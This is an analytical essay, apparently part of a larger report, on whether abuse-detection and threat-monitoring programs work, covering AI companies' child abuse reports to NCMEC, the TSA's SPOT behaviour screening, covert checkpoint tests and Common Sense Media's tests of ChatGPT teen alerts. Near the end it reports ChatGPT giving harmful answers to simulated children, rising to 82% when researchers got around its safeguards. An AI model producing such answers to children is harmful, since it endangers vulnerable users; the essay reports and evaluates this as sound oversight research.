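Anthropic breaks its reports down by how it detected the abuse. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

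A hash match means somebody has seen the file before. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding it to the list they share with companies, which had 12.1 million entries at the end of 2025. A correct match is therefore strong evidence that the user had an illegal file, but weak evidence about new abuse. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. However, someone who uploads an old image may also be abusing another child, and that image may be the only thing that brings him to the attention of police.

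A classifier can detect a photograph taken yesterday. If the classifier is right, a child may be in danger now. But it judges by how the image looks, and the person shown may be an adult or may not exist. Anthropic's 2,018 reports could include mistakes, AI-generated images, old images missing from the list of known abuse images, and several pictures of the same child, so the total is not a count of newly abused children.

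Before November 2026, companies had published little about how well classifiers detect child abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers until OpenAI released its own that month, with evaluation results. OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive images, which would nearly double precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive). At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.

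Even if the new tool finds as many images as the old one, that doesn't show how many images both miss. Testing for misses is also harder with child abuse material than with other kinds of misuse, because US law forbids companies to test their AI models with such material, even if it is simulated, as OpenAI has pointed out.

### How many reports can police use?

In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports. It classed more than 18.8 million as usable and more than 4.5 million as informational. The two categories add up to about two million more than the total, and NCMEC doesn't explain why. The usable share is 88% if calculated from the usable count, or 79% if calculated by subtracting the informational reports from the total.

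Police may apply a stricter standard. Of the reports from Snapchat that police gave feedback on, they judged more than 80% impossible to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The share for all of Snapchat's reports could be lower, because officers may be more likely to comment on a bad report than a good one.

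NCMEC also lists companies most of whose reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. Four of the twelve companies on the 2025 list are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, but a company can stay off it even if nearly half of its reports lack this information.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, shows how little the number of reports reveals about their quality. It sent over 135,000 in 2025, and at first more than 90% of them were impossible to act on because they contained so little about the user. NCMEC raised the problem with xAI's staff and then with X Corp., a related company. By January 10, 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information, according to Fernández (2026), a letter from the company to the Senate. If those users account for all the reports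 from 2025, xAI had filed nearly five for each of them. The repair may have made tens of thousands of suspects traceable, yet xAI's total for 2025 is still 135,000.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans public web data for child abuse images before training its AI models on it. In 2025 the scanner flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed all of them from the data and reported them all to NCMEC, where they made up about one in twenty of all reports received that year.

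None of Amazon's reports contained a location or a suspect. NCMEC told the Senate that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" (The Washington Times, 2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that data from third parties wouldn't give the company enough information for a usable report.

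Public understanding of these reports changed twice within a year. In July 2025, the *New York Times* wrote about 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of that year, which sounded like a surge in AI-generated abuse images. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* pointed out that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form for different reasons. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80% of the 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated abuse material. Under this later interpretation, Amazon had found known abuse images in its training data.

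In April 2026, Amazon told the Senate that human reviewers had now checked the flagged items and that 99.60% were false positives (Amazon, 2026). The reviewers confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

The scanner's precision was therefore 0.4%, although it rarely made a mistake about any single item. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If the number was two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. That error rate is fine for cleaning training data, because the company loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless pictures, but it is much too high for a list that goes to child abuse investigators. Amazon doesn't explain why a search for known images produced so many false matches. NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the company admitted to over-reporting so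 as not to miss anything, so the software may have accepted loose matches.

The false positives also distorted the national figures. NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, of which Amazon sent 1.1 million. Of the rest, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists just over 7,000 reports involving users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material, and more than 30,000 involving users who tried to generate it by uploading an image and writing a prompt. Another 133,000 contained too little information to tell how AI was involved.

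Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses of the 4,376 confirmed items, so NCMEC can still ask the sites to take them down.

### The detective's queue

In April 2024 Stanford researchers published a study of the CyberTipline based on interviews with 66 people from tech companies, law enforcement and civil society. Officers had more reports than they could handle, but the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* identifies a deeper problem, that officers couldn't tell which reports mattered. Two reports might each describe a person who uploaded a single image, with nothing in either to show that one would lead nowhere and the other to a man who was abusing a child.

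Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, illustrate the findings with an imaginary detective who starts the day with eight new reports. One contains a horrific new video, and the detective spends half an hour on it before realising that the user's case has already gone to local police. Three contain the same well-known meme of a naked child, which is illegal to share but doesn't point to a child in danger, and closing them takes 15 minutes. The detective can't safely open another file without a warrant because nobody at the platform had looked at it, and it turns out to be the same meme. The queue also contains an urgent case, a chat in which someone threatens to send a child's nude photo to the child's friends unless the child pays.

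When the researchers did their interviews, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police asked for it. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended the period to a year. But it also required companies to report enticement and trafficking, which made the queue longer. Platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. The change in the law is a much more likely cause of this rise than a twelvefold increase in trafficking, and Shehan considers the new figure a more realistic reflection of the crime.

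A mistake by the recipient can make the overload worse. Meta and NCMEC created a category for lower-priority sexual conversations, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of the task forces' queues, but a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta (2026) told the Senate that fixing the error in January 2026 cut the task forces' intake of reports without abuse images by about 45%.

In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into how eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, report child abuse. NCMEC wrote in a letter that all eight had significantly improved by August, according to the committee's summary, *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon, for example, now has people check what its scanner finds on the public web before it files a report. Discord planned to combine its reports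 into 12-hour batches, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Both changes should help investigators and will reduce the number of reports.

### Why companies over-report

A company that knowingly fails to report abuse material can face heavy fines. The law protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make and sets no penalty for empty or mistaken reports. Checking each case costs money and exposes staff to horrific images. A cautious legal department will therefore prefer to report anything doubtful and leave the checking to others.

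Publicity encourages the same behaviour. NCMEC complained to Grassley that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Meta told him in a letter that it reports more than any of its peers.

These incentives apply only to material a company has found, so a company that wants fewer reports can search less. The government can't easily fix this by ordering companies to search. US courts have so far treated the companies' scanning as voluntary, but if the government directed it, judges could regard it as a search without a warrant and throw out the evidence. NCMEC has to be careful even when advising companies on what to report, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it counts as a government entity or agent.

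The best argument for tolerating many useless reports is that a single good one can rescue a child. In February 2026, NCMEC received a report with images of a baby boy being abused. Its analysts judged that the images were new and used the metadata to find a possible address in Louisiana. Within five hours of receiving the information, state investigators had identified the child and arrested the offender.

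This is a good reason to send a doubtful report if it identifies a user, since the Stanford study found that officers often can't tell in advance which uploader is abusing a child. It doesn't justify reports like Amazon's, because the Louisiana case depended on data that led to a house, and police can't investigate a report with no location or suspect.

Useless reports also take up time that investigators could spend on other children. In a hypothetical case where closing a useless report takes five minutes and a proper investigation takes 20 hours, 10,000 useless reports would take as much time as about 42 investigations. If one investigation in 20 uncovers ongoing abuse, about two abused children would not be found.

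### Measures closer to a rescued child

NCMEC warns on its *Data Insights* page that its figures do not measure how common these crimes are or how many cases police open. The measures in this table would show more about what the reports achieve.

| Measure | Who has the data | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are usable | NCMEC | National totals, and a list of the worst companies |
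| Share that police investigate | Police forces | No national figure from NCMEC |
| Children identified | NCMEC and police | Totals that combine many sources |
| Time from upload to a child's safety | Companies, NCMEC and police | Individual cases |

NCMEC could publish the share of reports that are usable for every company, not just the worst. It would also need to publish the number of reports each company submits, because a company could raise its share by withholding reports with little information, including some that the law requires.

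The share investigated is harder to obtain because the data is scattered among police forces. In *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Pfefferkorn called on police to work with outside researchers to show how many reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecutions. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC for figures including the number of AI-related reports it had made available to police. That number would be useful, but it would not show what police did with the reports.

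Shehan testified that police have identified more than 36,000 children in abuse images with NCMEC's help. That total comes from both company reports and files that police seized from offenders, so it doesn't measure what the companies contributed. A better model, from the same testimony, is NCMEC's record of cases from images that foreign police submitted. NCMEC has tracked more than 2,500 of these cases since 2020, and nearly 700 children have been identified from them, or a little more than one child for every four cases. NCMEC could calculate the same ratio for new images from each AI company. It would still have to decide whom to credit when several companies report the same child, and police might have found some of the children anyway.

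Measures of time can mislead if they leave out unfinished cases. NCMEC says websites take an average of 2.6 days to remove images after it notifies them. But Shehan testified that more than 45% of the platforms NCMEC notified in 2025 hadn't removed everything within 12 days, so the average presumably excludes images that were still online. An average time to find a child would have the same flaw if it covered only the children police found.

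## Airport behaviour detection and social media vetting: do the warning signs predict anything?

While an abuse image is evidence of a crime that has already happened, a threat typed into a chatbot may only be a sign of one that could happen later. Reviewers at an AI company rely on such signs to decide whether a user is dangerous, so the company needs to know whether people who show them are more dangerous than people who don't.

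The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, spent about $900 million between 2007 and 2012 on a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). SPOT officers watched travellers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and by 2012 about 3,000 of them worked at 176 airports. Most of the figures below come from *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

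### From the queue to an arrest

SPOT officers worked in pairs near the security checkpoint. TSA's 2011 procedures listed 94 signs, each worth points. TSA estimated that an officer could assess an average passenger in under 30 seconds. Travellers who scored above a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers kept adding points during the conversation. If the total passed a second threshold, or the search turned up something like a forged passport, they called the police.

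GAO counted what happened at 49 airports over fiscal years 2011 and 2012.

| Step | Travellers | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for extra screening | about 61,000 | – |
| Police called | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Arrested | 365 | 4% |

More than 99% of the travellers SPOT officers picked out were not arrested. Terrorists are so rare that this alone doesn't make the program a bad one, and 13 minutes of extra screening is a fairly small imposition.

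The reasons for the arrests are a bigger problem. TSA's database had no category for terrorism. Its six categories were forged documents, illegal immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". GAO considered the arrest records too unreliable to report how many arrests fell into each category.

TSA officials said the air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to look for links to terrorism, but had no documents to support that number. They also said the other agencies rarely, if ever, told them what the investigations found. As examples, TSA gave GAO three reports on travellers who were carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. Police had interviewed the travellers and let them board their flights.

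Officers also differed widely in how often they sent people for extra screening, from none to as many as 26 people per 160 hours of work. At least 76 of the 2,199 officers were not connected to any case in two years. TSA suggested that the rates varied because airports differ in their passengers and in how readily the police respond, and the airport did account for more of the variation than any other factor GAO tested. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently, and TSA had not yet tested whether two officers watching the same passenger would give the same score.

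### What research says about spotting liars

GAO reviewed four meta-analyses that together pooled the results of more than 400 studies from the past 60 years. On average, people who tried to tell lies from truth by watching somebody's behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Police officers and others with relevant training did no better than anyone else. Fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact were only weakly related to lying. One review GAO consulted found that people move their hands, feet and legs less when they lie, contrary to what most people believe.

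A small 2010 study tested a similar program at an airport abroad. Security officials were more likely to question travellers chosen for their behaviour than travellers chosen at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with travellers who looked like them. The researchers concluded that the original difference "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

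The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, objected that most of this research involved trivial lies told in laboratories, whereas a suicide attacker has a lot to fear. It also argued that SPOT looked for simple emotions such as fear and didn't try to identify liars or terrorists directly. GAO replied that some of the studies covered high-stakes lying, for example in a police interview with an accused murderer.

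In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave DHS some support on emotions. It found that the evidence linking behaviour to mental states was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and absent for complex states such as terrorist intent. An officer may be able to see that a traveller is frightened, but many people fear flying, missing a connection or the officer.

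TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs, including the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that only three of the sources provided valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them for. News articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites made up 137 of the sources, and another 21 contained no original research. The remaining 20 did contain original research, but five fell below accepted research standards and 12 didn't apply to the sign in question. That left 28 of the 36 signs without valid evidence, and seven of the other eight had only one valid source each.

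This doesn't prove that the 28 signs were useless, since a sign can work even if nobody has studied it. But TSA had been using behavioural signs at airports for a decade, so it had had plenty of opportunity to study them.

### The comparison with random passengers

DHS attempted to test SPOT directly. In 2007 its science directorate hired a contractor to study whether the program could identify high-risk passengers, and the results came out in April 2011. Over 11 months, officers at 43 airports gave the same extra screening to 71,589 randomly chosen travellers and 23,265 travellers chosen by SPOT. Travellers counted as high-risk if they had forged documents, carried serious prohibited or illegal items, or were arrested. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes was used.

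This was the right kind of comparison, because an arrest rate of 0.6% means little without the arrest rate for people searched at random. But GAO judged the results inconclusive, mainly because the two groups didn't get the same treatment.

The most serious flaw was in the points system. A traveller chosen by SPOT began the extra screening with enough points to pass the first threshold, while a traveller chosen at random usually began with close to zero. Both needed the same total before officers called the police. The SPOT group was therefore much more likely to meet a police officer, which had to happen before anyone could be arrested.

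In an invented example, one traveller in 100 is wanted on a warrant in both the SPOT group and the random group. Officers call the police for 14% of the SPOT group and 1% of the random group, and the police check everyone they meet for warrants. SPOT then produces 14 times as many arrests per traveller because officers call the police 14 times as often, even though it is no better than chance at finding wanted people.

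The arrests fit this explanation. Everyone arrested from the random group had forged documents or prohibited or illegal items, which a search can reveal. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry. GAO noted that when the study left out arrests, SPOT was only "slightly more likely" to find forged documents and prohibited or illegal items. This is hard to reconcile with even the lowest published figure, a fourfold advantage. The public version of the audit omits the detailed results because TSA considered them sensitive.

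Officers also knew which passengers had been chosen through SPOT, and may have searched the others less carefully because they expected to find nothing. One of the study's outside advisers suggested having some officers choose the passengers and different officers screen them without knowing how they had been chosen.

The sampling had problems too. The contractor had proposed drawing airports from a list of 143, but TSA used 43 whose local officials had agreed to take part. Officers screened 61% of the random group between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT group, so the random group had a larger share of summer travellers. At one airport, officers called out a number that seemed random to them, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check on the work, nine of them in the last two months.

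Not every mistake in the study favoured SPOT. Some airport officials thought it unreasonable to search certain types of traveller and left them out of the random group. GAO thought these travellers were potentially lower-risk than average. If so, leaving them out would have made the random group look more dangerous and SPOT look less effective. Given the study's flaws, nobody could tell from it whether SPOT worked or failed.

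A second part of the study looked at which signs were associated with bad outcomes among nearly 250,000 travellers whom SPOT had already picked out. The contractor reported that 14 of 41 signs were. When GAO reran the analysis on all the cases, it found 18 signs that were more common among high-risk travellers and 20 that were more common among the others (some signs could be in both groups, because the study used several outcomes). GAO warned that the data were unreliable. The 20 signs may also be misleading because everyone in the data had already scored enough points to be picked out. In such a group, a sign can look reassuring because people without it needed other, more predictive signs to reach the threshold.

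DHS replied that the limitations were too small to overturn the result, and that its advisory committee agreed SPOT was substantially better than random screening. GAO pointed out that the committee had met for one day to evaluate the results, without seeing the list of signs, the data or the full final report. GAO recommended limiting the program's funding until TSA had better evidence. DHS refused, arguing that airport security consists of connected layers and that weakening one might harm the others. DHS was assuming that SPOT contributed to security, which was the point in dispute.

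### Why an arrest for drugs doesn't validate a search for terrorists

Even if the study had been flawless and SPOT really was several times better than chance at finding forged passports and drugs, that might not show it could find terrorists. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, had made this objection in a 2008 report on behaviour detection. According to GAO's summary, JASON thought such studies wrongly treated catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as equivalent to catching terrorists.

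A smuggler and a bomber both have something to hide from the same officer, so if both are nervous about it, success in catching smugglers is some evidence that the method would also catch bombers. Catching a drunk traveller or someone with an old warrant is weaker evidence, because the drunk isn't hiding anything and the other person may have forgotten the warrant. An attacker who has rehearsed, or who expects to die, may be calmer than either. JASON also noted that a nervous traveller who turns out to be guilty of something may have been nervous for another reason.

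In its 2012 plan for measuring its behaviour detection program, TSA gave itself a score of zero for its data on how the outcomes it could count related to actual terrorists. It didn't expect ever to measure that relationship precisely.

The same caution applies to AI companies. If a chatbot company reports a user for threats, and police search the user's home and find only cannabis, an arrest for the cannabis isn't evidence that the company can recognise a future killer. The case of the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI is stronger evidence that monitoring works, because he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, which is closely related to the harm OpenAI feared.

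### Programs with no definition of success

The DHS inspector general's office (DHS OIG) audited SPOT to determine how far the program screened passengers objectively and cost-effectively (*Transportation Security Administration's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques*, 2013). The auditors had to drop that question because TSA had no structure in place for answering it. They asked instead whether the program, as set up, could ensure such screening, and concluded that it couldn't.

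TSA measured the program's activity by recording prohibited items, undeclared currency and immigration violations, but it had never established why finding these things meant that the program was achieving its goal of identifying people who threatened aviation. By TSA's own figures, the program cost about $205 million in fiscal year 2012 and led to 199 arrests, or about $1 million per arrest. A single arrest that prevented a bombing would have justified the cost, but without a definition of success, nobody could tell whether the program was good value.

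The records were poor. Among more than 110,000 entries, 7,019 didn't identify the officers properly and 1,194 described travellers who hadn't met the criteria for extra screening. If a manager didn't review an entry within 72 hours, the system accepted it anyway. After giving the auditors a copy of the database, TSA corrected errors in it without telling them. DHS OIG reported 2,214 calls to the police at all airports in 2012, about half the yearly average that GAO calculated for just 49 airports over two years. The number of calls may have fallen, the two offices may have counted differently, or one of the figures may be wrong.

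TSA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but disputed the claim that it had no performance measures. In November 2012 it finished a plan with 40 measures, and by June 2013 it had collected some information for 18 of them. TSA estimated in the plan that it would need at least three years before it could report on effectiveness.

Some officers seem to have treated the number of passengers they picked out as a measure of success. An internal TSA investigation at Newark airport found no formal quota, but it found that officers widely believed picking out more passengers led to promotion. TSA later warned managers in its plan not to collect individual officers' numbers, because officers might take them as a measure of performance and increase them.

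DHS made a similar mistake with social media. After the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, senators asked it to check visa applicants' social media accounts. The department began a series of pilots and planned to base a department-wide program on them. DHS OIG's *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017) examined three of the pilots.

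In the first, immigration officials used a search tool to look for refugee applicants' social media accounts. They counted how many applicants had confirmed accounts, probable accounts or none. Nobody had decided beforehand what number would count as a success, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the result was good or bad.

The second pilot tested another tool, on applicants who had volunteered their user names. Officials rejected it because the accounts it found often didn't match the applicants. This was probably sensible, and it shows that a pilot can be useful without formal criteria. But officials had set no benchmark for matching accuracy, so a more enthusiastic manager could have approved the tool on the same evidence. The third pilot, run by immigration enforcement, listed things to measure but had no plan for using the measurements to judge whether the pilot had worked.

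Good criteria for the second pilot might have required the tool to find the right account for 90% of applicants who had one, and to attach the wrong account to no more than one applicant in 100 (both figures are invented). Meeting these criteria would only have shown that officials could find people's accounts. The department would have needed a separate test of whether anything in those accounts predicted a threat.

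The inspector general made one recommendation, that DHS set measurable objectives and standards for its pilot programs. DHS agreed, but the inspector general kept the recommendation open because the department hadn't yet provided documents showing that it had done this.

### The same test at an AI company

An AI company has better evidence of people's intentions than a SPOT officer does. A user who writes that he will shoot his former girlfriend has revealed much more than a traveller who swallows oddly. But not everyone who makes a threat means it, so the company still needs to know how much more often harm follows when its systems flag a user than when they don't.

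To find out whether its warning signs predict anything, an AI company would first write down which outcome it was looking for and what difference would count as success. It would then compare flagged users with a random sample of unflagged ones. For a detector of violent threats, the outcome might be an arrest for violence within a year, and success might mean that such arrests are at least 100 times more common among flagged users.

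The company could easily avoid some of TSA's mistakes by mixing flagged and unflagged conversations, removing the flags and having reviewers judge them all by the same standard. Reviewers can read a transcript without knowing whether it was flagged, whereas airport officers see warning signs such as sweating for themselves.

Arrests would be harder to interpret. If the company reports flagged users to the police, those users will be arrested more often partly because of the reports, just as SPOT's travellers were arrested more often because officers called the police. Successful interventions would distort the comparison in the other direction, because a man whom the police stop before he commits a murder may look like a false alarm. The company would therefore need to record how strong the evidence was when it flagged each user, as well as what happened later. For lesser violations, it could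 also withhold a warning from a random share of flagged users and see how they behave, though it couldn't ethically do this with credible threats to kill.

Because violence is so rare, the random sample has to be very large to include any cases the detector missed. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, the detector missed 120 people who were planning violence, or about one in 10 million of the users it didn't flag. The company would need a random sample of about 30 million users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes each, reviewing them would keep about 1,250 people busy for a year. A sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none, which would only confirm that such users are rare.

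The test is practical for more common violations. If one unflagged user in 1,000 is running a scam, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten scammers. But detecting scams wouldn't show that the company can detect planned violence, just as catching smugglers didn't show that SPOT could detect terrorists. The company could also take more of its sample from users who scored just below the threshold for a flag, where missed cases are probably more common. It would still miss people who plan an attack without writing anything that raises their score.

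Privacy is the other obstacle. DHS's study subjected more than 70,000 people who hadn't seemed suspicious to a pat-down and a search. In an equivalent test, a company's employees would read the conversations of users who had done nothing to attract attention, including conversations about illness, sex or a failing marriage. To learn what happened to these users, the company would also have to identify them and check their names against police records. An independent body could do the matching and give the company only totals, but it would still need the users' names, and many accounts don't include a real name.

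Privacy exemptions can also bias the sample. A company might reasonably leave out customers who are exempt from human review, as some of Microsoft's are. If these customers are less likely than average to misuse the service, the sample will overstate how dangerous unflagged users are and make the detector seem less useful than it is. If they are more likely to misuse it, the bias will be in the opposite direction. The company couldn't find out which without reading these customers' conversations, which it had promised not to do.

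## Covert tests of airport checkpoints and chatbots

In the earlier example, an AI company would have to review a random sample of about 30 million unflagged users to be fairly sure of finding even one person planning violence whom its detector had missed. A covert test avoids this search because the testers plant cases they know the program should catch, without telling the people who run it. If they plant 100 cases and the program catches 60, they know it missed 40, which the program's own records can't show.

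### Inspectors with prohibited items

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security sends staff through US airport checkpoints with prohibited items to see whether TSA officers find them. The detailed results are classified. In June 2015, ABC News cited officials briefed on a recent round of tests, reporting that testers had got through in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of about 96%. In one attempt, an alarm went off and an officer patted the tester down but missed a fake explosive.

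John Roth, the inspector general, gave no failure rate in his public testimony. He told a House committee in November 2015 that his staff had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and that the results were consistent at every airport. He called the results disappointing and troubling, and blamed the equipment, TSA's procedures and human error. His testimony establishes that the failures were serious and widespread, but the 96% figure comes only from the leak.

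If the leaked numbers are right, 70 attempts were plenty for this purpose. With a sample that small, the true failure rate for tests of this kind could have been anywhere from about 88% to 98%, but even 88% would not have been reassuring.

Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, reassigned TSA's acting head when the story broke. He ordered new training for officers, changes to procedures, a re-evaluation of the screening equipment and more covert tests. TSA also ended a practice of sending some travellers it hadn't vetted in advance through lanes with lighter screening.

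The inspector general ran another round of tests in 2017. His public summary again described weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures, but did not give a failure rate. ABC News asked a source familiar with the classified report whether the rate was 80%, and the source said that was approximately right. A fall from 96% to about 80% would be an improvement if the two rounds were equally difficult, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

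John Pistole, who ran TSA until 2014, had argued that such tests were unfairly hard because the testers knew the agency's procedures and could hide things better than a terrorist. Roth told the committee that he had designed his tests to reflect real conditions and that playing down their rigour would be misleading. Even if Pistole was right, a test by well-informed insiders helps estimate how well the checkpoint would stop a well-informed attacker, though it would be a poor estimate of how many ordinary travellers carry a forgotten knife on board.

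Weaknesses found by covert tests may also go unfixed. In 2019, GAO reported that TSA's covert testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process for resolving them, and that the agency had not formally resolved any by September 2018.

### Fake weapons on the X-ray screen

A few dozen tests can show that a checkpoint is failing, but they are too few to identify which officers are. To test individual X-ray operators, TSA and other screening agencies use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. Operators press a button if they see a threat, and a message then shows whether it was a projected image. They also get a message if they miss one. Because the software records where it puts every false weapon, it can calculate each operator's recall from ordinary shifts.

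An operator who presses the button for every bag would have perfect recall, so the software also needs to record alarms on bags without a projected image. Individual scores are still easy to over-interpret, because an operator who happens to get three guns in plain view will look better than a colleague who gets three knives seen edge-on. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) recommended pooling each person's results to get a large enough sample and using a large image library that represents the items operators are supposed to find.

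The false images may also make operators better at their jobs. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Real bombs are much rarer than that, and the false images make threats appear more often. If the images run all the time, the measured recall reflects operators' normal working conditions, but if an agency switches them on only for an evaluation, it will probably be too high.

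An AI company could do the same with its human reviewers by slipping invented conversations into their queue. In the earlier example, reviewers would see one real planner of violence for about every 1,100 flagged cases, which is rare enough for them to start dismissing everything. The effect might be smaller, because reading is a different task from searching a picture. Like projected images, invented conversations would test only the reviewer's decision, so they wouldn't reveal conversations that the software never flagged or reports that nobody acted on after a reviewer approved them.

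### Researchers posing as teenagers

Outsiders can open ChatGPT accounts, though they can't put invented cases into OpenAI's review queue. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive an alert in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". According to BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, software detects a concern, and a small team of trained staff then decides whether to alert the parent.

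Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on media and technology, had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts for several weeks when the new mode launched, and it then repeated the tests. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

To test the alerts, researchers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), a member of the group's staff reports that the wider testing did produce four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across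 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covers a smaller set of prompts, 251 of which child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource, such as a helpline.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It told reporters that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours, because it first checks that the adult is the parent. Most of the testing may therefore have "begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI says that once accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour. Common Sense Media replied that OpenAI had disclosed the delay only after the tests, and that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert.

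OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the failures, since a tester who starts typing as soon as an account is linked can easily finish before the link becomes active. It would also account for the four successes. Common Sense Media inferred from them that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. But the older accounts had both a long history and plenty of time for the link to become active, so either could explain the alerts. Fowler also mentions accounts that produced no alerts well after the delay. These support Common Sense Media's explanation, though neither he nor Tech Times UK says how many there were. A better test would use accounts linked a week earlier on which nobody had yet discussed anything sensitive.

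The answer matters to parents because a system that requires weeks of worrying conversations before sending an alert may miss a teenager who first opens up during a crisis. A gap of several hours on the first day would only be a nuisance.

In November, a second group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *Safety Not Found*, which Newsroom America summarises in *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). It found that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and 82% were when the researchers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. When a child appeared to be in crisis, the parent almost never received an alert.

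The group is almost certainly a renamed Center for Countering Digital Hate, which tested OpenAI's EU reporting form in 2025. It has the same initials and claims the center's *Fake Friend* (2025) as its own research. The old name was still on the center's *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026), an invitation to a webinar in September.

The Newsroom America article is a rewritten press release. It doesn't give the number of accounts or prompts, identify who graded the answers or include a reply from OpenAI. Without those details, the 41% figure is hard to interpret, and readers can't assume it measures the same thing as Common Sense Media's figures.

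### A bad answer and a missed alert are different failures

Suppose a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to die. ChatGPT might reply kindly and give her a helpline number, while nobody alerts her parents. Or it might give her dangerous advice, while the software flags the conversation and her mother receives an alert ten minutes later. In the first case the monitoring fails, and in the second the model does. News coverage of these tests tends to merge the two failures, but only the first bears on whether a monitoring program works.

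| Test | How the model answered | What the monitoring did |
|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend*, August 2025 | 638 of 1,200 responses harmful | Parental alerts didn't exist yet |
| EU reporting form, September 2025 | No rate, because the testers picked the 20 worst answers | One reply to 20 reports |
| Common Sense Media, October 2026 | Missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals | No alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, four on older ones |
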